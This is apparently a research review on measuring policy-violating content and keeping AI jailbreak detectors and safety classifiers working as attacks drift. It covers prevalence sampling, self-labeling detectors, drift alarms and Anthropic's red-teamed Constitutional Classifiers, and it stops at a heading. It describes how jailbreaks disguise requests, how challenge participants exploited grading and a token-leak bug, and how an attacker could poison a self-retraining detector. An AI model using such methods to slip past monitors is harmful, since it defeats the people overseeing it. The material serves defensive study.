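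OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 score of 82.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard on the test set OpenAI published in 2022, compared with 79.8% for the general-purpose model GPT-5 Thinking. F1 combines precision with the share of violations caught. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform the reasoning models, so it is still worth collecting labels from real traffic.

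### Estimating what got through

Platforms often publish a "proactive rate", the share of removed content that they found before anyone reported it. Facebook (2021) gave a rate of over 97% for hate speech but acknowledged that the rate does not show how much the company missed. A platform that finds 97 posts itself and removes 3 more after reports has a proactive rate of 97%, whether it missed 10 other posts or 10,000.

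Prevalence sampling estimates how many violations get past a platform's moderation. Meta's *Prevalence* explains how the company takes a random sample of content views, labels what people saw and calculates the share that broke the rules. Meta counts views because a post that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody sees. An AI company could similarly label a random sample of the exchanges its safeguards let through.

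Suppose reviewers find 5 violations among 10,000 randomly chosen items. The estimated prevalence is 0.05%, but chance has a large effect on so small a count. The ends of an exact 95% interval are the rates $p_L$ and $p_U$ that satisfy

$$P(K \ge 5 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(K \le 5 \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where $K$ is the number of violations in the sample. The interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.117%. If the next sample contained 10 violations, the estimate would double, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

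A sample with no violations does not show that there are none. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no violations in a sample of 10,000 items shows only that the violation rate is probably below 0.03%. Meta often publishes only an upper limit of this kind for the rarest violations, such as terrorist propaganda.

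### Harms of one in a million

The AI service in the earlier example receives 10 million requests a day and misses 5 harmful ones, or one in two million. A random sample of 10,000 requests has a 0.5% chance of including any of them. If a new jailbreak raised the number of misses to 40 a day, the chance would still be 4%. Showing that a harm is no more common than one in a million requests would take labeling about 3 million requests and finding no violations.

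Stratified sampling makes better use of the labels. The operator divides traffic into groups, labels a larger share of the riskier ones and corrects for this when combining the results:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of all traffic in group $h$, $n_h$ is the number of items labeled in that group, and $k_h$ is the number of violations found.

Suppose a platform passes 10 million requests a day, 10 of which are harmful, and 8 of those are among the 10,000 with the highest risk scores. The operator finds those 8 by labeling all 10,000. Labeling another 10,000 chosen at random from the remaining 9.99 million will almost certainly find nothing. Together, the two samples give an estimate of 0.8 harmful requests per million, close to the true rate of 1. But finding none in the random sample is consistent with a rate of up to 0.03% in the low-risk group, or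 about 3,000 harmful requests a day. Stratified sampling finds more examples and can reveal a rise in misuse that resembles known cases, but it cannot rule out a large amount of misuse that receives low risk scores.

Pinterest samples this way every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a sampling weight

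$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is its number of views and $s_j$ its risk score. The exponents set how much each of these matters, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives low-scoring items a chance of selection. The estimate then divides each sampled item's contribution by its probability of selection. If the risk score becomes outdated, the estimate gets less precise but stays unbiased.

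Over a year of daily runs, this method found between 6 and 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest could typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. By Dobi and colleagues' approximation, a simple random sample would need to contain roughly 500 to 900 violations a day to be that precise, which is more than the number of harmful requests the AI service above misses in three months.

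Mistakes in labeling matter more as violations become rarer. Suppose a language model correctly flags 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. If true prevalence is 0.05%, the measured figure is about 0.147%, nearly three times too high. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta^{(L)} - f}{r - f}$$

Here $\theta^{(L)}$ is the measured prevalence, $r$ is the share of violations the labeler catches, and $f$ is its false positive rate. The correction works only if the operator knows $f$ accurately. In this example, an operator who assumed $f$ was 0.15% would calculate a negative prevalence. For a harm with a prevalence of one in a million, the labeler would produce about 1,000 false flags for every real case, so people would have to check everything it flagged.

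### Changed labels and changed rules

Prevalence can also appear to change when only the labeling has changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) give a cause for each of these changes in measured prevalence.

| Content | Period | Before | After | Cause given by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | to Q4 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
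| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | to Q4 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | Better reviewer training and workflows |
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models that closed enforcement gaps |

The Instagram figure rose because reviewers labeled the samples differently, so it is not evidence that the site became worse. Some of the fall on Facebook in the last row could also come from a change in labeling, since Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to help measure prevalence. Pinterest keeps the model that labels its samples independent of the classifiers that enforce its rules, which reduces the risk that a violation the classifiers miss will also be labeled harmless in the sample.

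Correct labels can become wrong when the rules change. In the same March announcement, Meta said it would remove posts about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when the posts also contained signs of a threat. Labels that reviewers gave such posts under an earlier rule may no longer apply. AI companies have the same problem when they rewrite a classifier constitution.

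An ordinary check for labeling mistakes may miss outdated labels. Markov and colleagues split their training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. They then checked a random sample of the examples where the classifier and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabeled, they had the whole disputed group relabeled. This finds scattered mistakes, but after a rule change both halves contain the same outdated labels, so the classifiers learn to reproduce them.

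A company therefore has to find and relabel the examples that the new rule affects, in both its training data and its tests. Pinterest records which version of the policy and prompt produced each label, and periodically relabels old samples so that figures from different periods are comparable. Its system can label more than a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. Experts still need to prepare a set of correct answers under the new rule to check that the language model applies it properly.

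Classifiers that read the policy at run time do not need retraining when the policy changes, but their test sets still need relabeling. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its 2022 dataset, it had to adapt one policy to account for changes since then. Otherwise, some correct applications of the newer rule would have counted as errors.

### Coded language

Users learn which words lead to removal and replace them. Some write "unalive" for "kill", and drug sellers use code words for their products. Altered spelling is easier to counter than substitute words. OpenAI's 2022 classifier handled typos and spaced-out letters poorly, but developers can add misspelt examples to the training data.

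An ordinary word that drug sellers use as code is harder to moderate. Blocking the word also blocks its innocent uses, and its meaning may differ between communities or change within weeks. Labelers who do not know the code will mark the posts as harmless, so measured prevalence could fall as more sellers adopt it, even though drug sales on the platform are rising. Prevalence sampling catches these posts only if someone who follows the community explains the code to the labelers.

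Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company's newer systems can understand code words, slang and the changing meanings of emoji. They cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Meta gives no separate accuracy figure for coded language. An AI company has an advantage with coded requests, because the base model must understand a request before it can help. A much smaller safety classifier may fail to understand it.

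### Appeals and wrongful removals

When a moderator upholds an appeal, the platform gets a label for a false positive. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the training data for Meta's moderation models included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. These decisions are useful because they often concern borderline posts and because a person has rechecked the first decision. But they cover only content the platform acted on, so they include none of the violations it missed.

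The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If users appeal 30 of those 90 removals and reviewers restore 24 of the posts, the error rate appears to be 2.4% when it is really 9%. Making appeals harder would lower the apparent rate further. Counts of restored posts can also include mistakes that the platform found without an appeal, as Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* does.

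A random sample of removed posts avoids this bias. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company labels such a sample to estimate the share of its actions that were correct. At the end of the first half of 2026, this share averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. This second figure is a share of all content rather than of Meta's actions. If users posted 200 billion items, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 million wrongful removals.

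An AI company can measure false positives in the same way, even when harms are rare. The service in the earlier example blocks 5,095 requests a day, few enough for a language model to label them all and for people to check a sample.

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review in June 2026, and that the company expected that share to grow by the end of the year. Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays complaints from Meta employees that the AI removes legitimate posts and handles nuance badly, especially in languages other than English. The employees also say users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

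Both accounts could be true, since Meta's figures are averages and performance in some languages could be much worse. Precision figures for each language would help settle the question, but the number of appeals would not, because it could fall if users found it harder to appeal. As AI takes over more review, Meta will have fewer new human decisions for training and checking its models.

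## JailbreaksOverTime: ten months of attacks on chatbots

AI companies get few labeled jailbreaks from user reports or random samples of traffic. So researchers have tested whether a jailbreak detector can label its own training data, and whether a company can notice drift without labeling anything.

### Building a dated collection of jailbreaks

Researchers need dated attacks to measure how a detector's performance declines over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assembles 3,900 universal jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

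About 3,000 of them come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and found 76 suitable jailbreaks. The votes do not show how often people used each one, so the researchers simulated ten uses a day. Each simulated user had an even chance of being a novice, who prefers jailbreaks with many net votes $v_i$, or an experienced user, who prefers those gaining votes fastest:

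$$P_{\text{novice}}(i) = \frac{\max(v_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(v_j, 0)}, \qquad P_{\text{experienced}}(i) = \frac{\max(dv_i/dt,\, 0)}{\sum_j \max(dv_j/dt,\, 0)}$$

Suppose three jailbreaks have 600, 300 and 100 net votes and are gaining 5, 5 and 40 votes a day. A novice picks the third 10% of the time and an experienced user picks it 80% of the time, so it makes up 45% of the day's sample on average.

The other 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a research collection of prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Its labels were too unreliable to train a detector, so Piet and colleagues filtered and relabeled the prompts, largely by hand. They rejected more than 1,000 role-playing stories that worked for only one purpose. Most jailbreaks in both sources had a blank for the harmful request. The researchers filled each blank with a different request so that a detector could not succeed by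 memorising requests.

The harmless prompts come from real conversations in WildChat. To find any jailbreaks among them, Piet and colleagues had a small open model, Mistral, answer every prompt. They read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool had flagged and found 54 jailbreaks.

The dataset is therefore partly simulated. Real people wrote the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts, but the researchers estimated how often most of the jailbreaks were used and added most of the harmful requests.

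### A detector that labels its own training data

Piet and colleagues trained a detector, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the next nine. With its false positive rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then tried retraining the detector every week, with people labeling only the first month of prompts. At the end of each week after that, the current detector labels every prompt that arrived. The system then trains a new detector on all the prompts labeled so far and uses it for the next week's prompts.

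Over the nine months, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate, and the self-labeling detector missed 0.3%. A detector retrained every week on the correct labels also missed 0.3%, so human labeling would not have lowered the miss rate.

Self-labeling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A new variant usually resembled older ones closely enough for the current detector to label it correctly. Retraining on that variant then helped the detector recognize the next one.

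These small error rates are based on few examples. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 20 prompts in the test data, a false positive rate of 0.1%, and missed about a dozen jailbreaks, a miss rate of 0.3%.

### When self-labeling reinforces mistakes

Piet and colleagues also tested less favourable conditions. The table gives miss rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector and first training period | Retraining | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
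|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main detector, one month | Weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Main detector, one week | Weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Main detector, one week | Monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Main detector, one week | Every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Smaller model, one month | Weekly | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Small classifier on a frozen model, one month | Weekly | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

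With only one week of human labels, retraining a detector on its own labels worked worse than leaving it unchanged. Self-labeling also hurt performance when the researchers kept the language model fixed and retrained only a small classifier on top of it. Every version became nearly perfect when trained on correct labels, so the detectors were able to learn the new jailbreaks, and the problem was errors in their own labels.

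Retraining the detector on only the half of the new data it was least certain about raised its miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%. OpenAI's active learning also favours uncertain examples, but people label them. A detector that labels its own data is most likely to mislabel the examples it is uncertain about.

The dataset also makes self-labeling look safer than it would be on live traffic, because about one in six of its prompts is a jailbreak. At a 0.1% false positive rate, more than 99% of the detector's jailbreak labels are correct. The service in the earlier example receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. At the same error rates, its detector would label about 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones as jailbreaks, so only 1% of those labels would be correct. Retraining on them could teach the detector to block more harmless requests each week. A company could use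 a stricter threshold for labeling than for blocking, or have people or a larger model check the flagged requests first.

A sudden new kind of attack causes the opposite error. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on 1,600 prompts from an automated attack unlike anything in its training data, and it caught 9% of them. If those prompts had arrived in one week, about 1,460 of them would have entered the next round of training labeled as harmless. Those errors would stay in the training data, because the system keeps all its earlier labels.

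An attacker who knew about the retraining could find a jailbreak that the detector misses and send it thousands of times, so that the next version learns to accept it. As with the poisoned spam filters, the attacker would not need access to the training system. Piet and colleagues did not test such an attack. They assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

### Testing what a prompt does

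Their other method, active monitoring, checks how the model behaves when it receives a suspicious prompt. It needs no training and no labels, and works in three steps:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer. If the answer looks harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that text, one at a time, and sends each version to a small model. The requests cover ten categories of harm. If the answers contain at least five categories, the system treats the text as a jailbreak.

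Counting the categories that the answers fall into separates universal jailbreaks from prompts that produce only one harmful answer. If the model ignores the new requests and keeps telling the same violent story, all ten answers fall into one category. The model refuses most of the requests if the text surrounding them has no special effect.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, but that figure includes many failed attempts. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate, so active monitoring was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks.

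It did much better than the self-trained detector on two automated attacks that neither had seen. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% in one attack and 79% in the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector. In the main dataset, it also caught three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could review what it finds and add new techniques to the detector's training data. This would also correct some of the false "harmless" labels that self-labeling creates.

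Active monitoring also misses some attacks. It does not flag jailbreaks that work for only one request, even if that request is dangerous. It also depends on the moderation tool in the first step, which looks for content such as violence and self-harm. That tool might not flag working attack code, so a company would need a filter suited to the misuse it wants to stop. Because the method runs only after the chatbot has answered, the first person to use a new jailbreak may already have what they wanted.

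### Public jailbreaks and skilled attackers

JailbreakChat shows how ordinary users found and copied jailbreaks in 2023. Its users wanted techniques that were easy to share, and their votes made the best ones visible to defenders too. An operator could have copied the site's list every week to get correctly labeled jailbreaks for free. But someone who wants help with a weapon has reason to keep a working technique secret and use it rarely.

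The dataset also leaves out attacks spread over several messages, automated attacks, and jailbreaks built for a single request. Piet and colleagues argue that these take more resources and are less common. Excluding them is reasonable for estimating how much misuse a service will face, but poorly suited to studying biological or cyber misuse, where a few determined people could do most of the harm.

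The slow drift may also come partly from how the dataset was built. Its 3,000 samples from JailbreakChat repeat only 76 jailbreaks, and a popular one keeps appearing as long as its votes remain high. The result is good evidence that a fixed detector decays even against public, copied attacks, but weak evidence that self-labeling would keep up with people who study the detector and change tactics to beat it.

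### Alarms based on classifier scores

Since labels are scarce, an operator would like to know when to spend money on them. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that watches only the scores a classifier produces. It compares the latest $w$ scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D_w = \sup_x \left|\hat F_w(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

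$\hat F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$, so $D_w$ is the largest gap between the two distributions. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of recent scores are at or below 0.5, the gap there is 0.35. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest $D_w$ in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

Leong tested every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes with 20 random seeds, for 800 runs in total. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. A run succeeded if the alarm sounded after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without the change. The alarm succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8% (86.6% in an earlier version of the paper). With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to sound.

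The alarm eventually sounded in all 800 runs. The 106 failures were runs where it sounded too early or on the unchanged stream.

The test was easy in one respect, because the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A classifier that recognises harmful prompts gives them higher scores, which sets off the alarm even if its accuracy has not changed. Leong says the benchmark measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

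An attack that fools the classifier can also leave its scores looking normal. Leong tested the alarms on 22 harmful prompts that an automated attack had altered until DeBERTa, one of the classifiers, scored them as safe. DeBERTa's alarm sounded in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard, another classifier, still scored most of the prompts as harmful, and its alarm sounded in 14 of 40 runs. Monitoring a second classifier can therefore help, though 22 prompts are too few to show how much.

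Rare attacks are even harder to notice. In one simulation, the alarm detected changed prompts 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of traffic. Another statistical test, which adds up small deviations over time, lowered this threshold to 4% but took about 930 prompts. In the running example, harmful requests make up 0.001% of traffic. Watching only the 5.5% of requests that a first-stage probe escalates would raise their share to at most 0.018%, which is still far too low. Such an alarm might work better on a single account, where an attacker's requests could make up most of the traffic.

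Changes in harmless traffic cause false alarms. When Leong mixed conversations, code and creative writing into the traffic, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Using the mixed traffic to set the threshold lowered the rate to 2.6%, but an operator would have to repeat this whenever usage changed. The alarm is useful for detecting changes in usage, but it cannot determine whether the new requests are harmful.

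### Adjusting the threshold with conformal prediction

Leong also tried to adjust the classifier after an alarm using conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels for each input. On suitable data, the set contains the correct label at least a chosen share of the time, here 90%. The operator takes $n$ labeled examples and calculates how badly the classifier did on each one:

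$$\alpha_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

Here $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The cutoff $\hat q$ is the $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ values $1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$, which is the 271st if $n$ is 300. For a new prompt, the set includes every label $y$ for which $1 - f(x)_y \le \hat q$.

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.3. If the classifier gives a prompt a 90% chance of being harmful, the set contains only "harmful". At 50%, neither label qualifies, so the set is empty. The system abstains when the set is empty or contains both labels, and the operator could then send the prompt to a person or a larger model.

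The 90% guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the labeled examples, which drift prevents. After an alarm, Leong's system therefore gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. It trains a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, the classifier's internal representations. From this model it estimates how much more common each old example would be in the new traffic, and limits that weight $w_i$ to between 0.1 and 10. The new cutoff is

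$$\hat q_w = \inf\left\{q : \sum_{i:\,\alpha_i \le q} \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j + 1} \ge 0.9\right\}$$

This is the smallest cutoff at which the weighted examples add up to 90%. It needs no new labels.

The adjustment failed for three of the four classifiers. The simple model separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every old example got the minimum weight of 0.1. With 300 examples, the formula then always picks the 279th smallest value instead of the 271st, a small fixed change that looks like adaptation but doesn't depend on the new traffic.

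The fourth classifier, DeBERTa, did better. On paraphrased harmful prompts, its coverage (the share of sets that contained the correct label) rose from 39.5% to 78.5%. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions also raised coverage on real jailbreaks for two of the others, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

These gains may be less useful than they look. A system that always returned both labels would have 100% coverage without classifying anything, and Leong did not measure how often the adjusted system abstained. All the labeled examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so reweighting the labeled examples could not add any information about harmful ones.

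### Estimating when a verdict is wrong

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) presents an alarm that estimates whether the classifier's verdicts are correct. It uses two probes that read the classifier's internal activations, one for inputs the classifier labels safe and one for those it labels unsafe. Each probe is trained on examples labeled under the operator's own policy and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. If that probability is below one half, the system reverses the verdict. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the system caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed.

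The alarm counts how often these estimates fall below 0.5 and below 0.95, separately for safe and unsafe verdicts. It compares each count with the rate $p_0$ in normal traffic, using a cumulative sum test. In its standard form, the test updates a running total after each item:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-e_t)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the estimate is below the limit and 0 otherwise, and $p_1$ is a higher rate that the operator wants to detect. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ passes a threshold. With $p_0 = 5\%$ and $p_1 = 10\%$, each estimate below the limit adds 0.69 and each of the others subtracts 0.054. At the normal rate, 100 items lower $S_t$ by about 1.7 on average, so it stays near zero. At the higher rate, they raise it by about 2.1.

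Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on Llama Guard with ten attack campaigns, each made up of items from a harm category that they had left out of the probes' training. After 2,000 normal items, the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from 0 to 30% over the next 19,000 items. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs with a campaign, at a median campaign share of 11.5%. By then, about 420 campaign items would have arrived. It also sounded in 14 of 90 runs without a campaign.

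A score-based alarm like Leong's also detected all 100 campaigns in this test. It was slightly slower, at a median of 13.4% of traffic, but had no false alarms in the same 90 runs. For detection alone, the simpler alarm seems at least as good.

The probes also let the operator repair the system with relatively few labels. After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items, retrains the probes, and checks the result on another 300. If the repair fails the check, the operator can label more items and try again up to three times before fine-tuning the classifier itself. In 79 of 100 cases, a repair passed the check within these attempts, and the median number of labels used was 600.

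A repaired system passed if its rates of misses and wrongful blocks were both within five percentage points of their levels before the attack. Of the 79 accepted repairs, 44 increased the share of unsafe items caught, 27 left it unchanged and 8 reduced it. The median gain was 1.4 points. Many of the repaired systems had therefore needed little repair or improved little.

Repeated repairs can make the alarm less sensitive, because the system adds each campaign to the reference traffic it treats as normal. Sandoval and Topcu tested five sequences of different campaigns. In two of them, a campaign raised no alarm after three or four earlier repairs, although the same kinds of harm had raised one in every run when they came first. In one sequence, attack material by then made up 54% of the reference traffic. Without an alarm, the operator collects no labels and does not learn whether the new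 campaign is doing damage.

The method also requires access to the classifier's internals, which a company has for its own classifier but may lack for one it rents. Labeling 300 recent items helps only if enough of them are harmful. If only 0.001% of traffic were harmful, those 300 items would almost certainly include no harmful ones, so the operator would need targeted sampling like Pinterest's.

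### Treating unusual prompts as attacks

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tested an alarm that examines each prompt separately, so it does not need attacks to make up a large share of traffic. They had found that Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12% to 50% when one of three jailbreak techniques disguised the wording. AdaptiveGuard detects disguised prompts by how they differ from ordinary ones.

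It represents each prompt as a vector $f(x)$ and measures how far this lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}, \qquad c \in \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training prompts vary, so a difference counts for less in a direction where they vary a lot. The system flags a prompt if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold. In the most accurate version, this threshold was the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances. The system then uses the flagged prompt to update a small part of the classifier.

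In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the alarm caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks (an F1 score of 96.1%). The classifier needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best performance on other prompts using the same technique. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

Every unusual prompt in this test was a jailbreak, so Yang and colleagues did not test whether AdaptiveGuard would flag unusual but harmless requests. Ordinary users also send long documents, program code and text in rare languages, while the prompts that defined "ordinary" for AdaptiveGuard were under 100 characters long. AdaptiveGuard could also miss a jailbreak written in short, plain language, because such a prompt could be close to the training data.

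The update experiments also used only jailbreaks that the alarm had flagged correctly, not its false alarms. The reported precision implies about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, the service in the running example would flag about 350,000 harmless requests a day. If it automatically updated itself on all of these as attacks, it would learn to block legitimate users whose work is unusual.

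## Constitutional Classifiers: repeated attack and retraining, 2025 to 2026

The detectors that Piet and colleagues tested were trained on jailbreaks already posted online. Anthropic instead uses language models to write most of the training data for its Constitutional Classifiers, which run alongside Claude to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The company has repeatedly paid people to break these classifiers, then redesigned them to fix the weaknesses those people found.

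### Training data from written rules

The method starts with a classifier constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes one for chemical weapons. Its blocked list covers help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and its allowed list covers topics such as school chemistry and wastewater treatment. The allowed list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. The base model is already trained to refuse those requests, and including them teaches the classifier to single out chemical weapons rather than anything that sounds criminal.

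Anthropic turns the constitution into training data in four steps:

1. A language model trained to answer everything writes requests on each topic in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Language models and simple programs translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
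4. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless requests from contractors and trains the classifier on everything.

Each example gets its label from the rule that produced it, so nobody has to label it by hand, even after the rules change. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier gained little from synthetic text, but the models that write such text have become much better since.

Adding training data generated from harmless topics raised the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones and could therefore use a stricter threshold. The researchers also found that they could reduce wrongful refusals by looking for topics the classifier blocked too often, adding them to the allowed list and retraining.

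The first systems used two classifiers. One read the request, and the other read the answer as Claude wrote it and stopped the answer once the estimated chance of harm passed a threshold. In 117 of 10,000 test attacks, the system released harmful information before the classifier stopped the answer.

### Two early systems and their tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They had to find one technique that would get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons, for a prize of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' own accounts that the participants spent between about 3,200 and 7,400 hours on the task. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

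The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for customers. Some of the best attacks exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers. Participants reworded a question until it was almost innocent, or got very long answers that scored points through length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software bug that let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

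Sharma and colleagues then built a system that needed less computing power and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the system's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than Claude's alone. This difference of about 19 conversations was too small to be statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions.

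These results come from two systems, so they don't show that either was both hard to break and practical to run. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the low refusal rate and the 4.4% came from the later system, which at that point had faced only automated attacks.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make one of the newer systems answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

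On 9 February, Jan Leike, a senior Anthropic researcher, announced that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had found a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder. On 13 February, Anthropic reported that someone had found one.

The four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025. Their techniques did not transfer easily to new questions. Even after solving seven, they needed at least three more hours for the eighth. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer contained enough correct detail, which a person trying to build a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it would have tried to repair them as attacks came in.

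### Retraining on variants of a few attacks

The repair method comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The paper assumes that an operator will miss a new jailbreak at first but find an example later, when reviewing past conversations. A language model then reads the example, summarises how it works and writes similar attacks that ask for other harmful things. The operator retrains the classifier on these variants and on harmless requests.

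Peng and colleagues tried this with six jailbreak techniques, three base models and the open classifier Llama Guard 2. They observed one example of each technique and had the language model try to write 1,000 variants of it. After retraining, the success rate of further attacks with the same techniques fell more than 240-fold. The success rate of altered versions that the classifier had not trained on, such as the same disguise with a different encoding, fell more than 15-fold.

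The variants accounted for much of the improvement. Retraining on the observed examples alone left an average success rate of 12% across both kinds of attack, compared with about 1.3% when the variants were included. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well against familiar attacks but much less well against altered ones. Wrongful refusals rose only slightly after retraining, though this may be partly because the harmless training requests came from WildChat, the same collection that the researchers used to measure refusals.

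All the altered attacks were versions of a technique the classifier had already encountered, so the 15-fold figure does not apply to entirely new techniques. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers who know how the retraining works might design attacks around it. The method suits harms that take many exchanges with a model, because the operator has time to respond, but it works too late when a single answer is enough to do serious damage.

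Anthropic later tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from its bounty programme, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The company split the prompts by date, generated variants from the earlier half and measured success on the later half. This is a better test than a random split because it keeps later attacks out of the training data. But the attackers who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained classifier, so they couldn't have adapted to it. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days.

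### Release with Claude Opus 4

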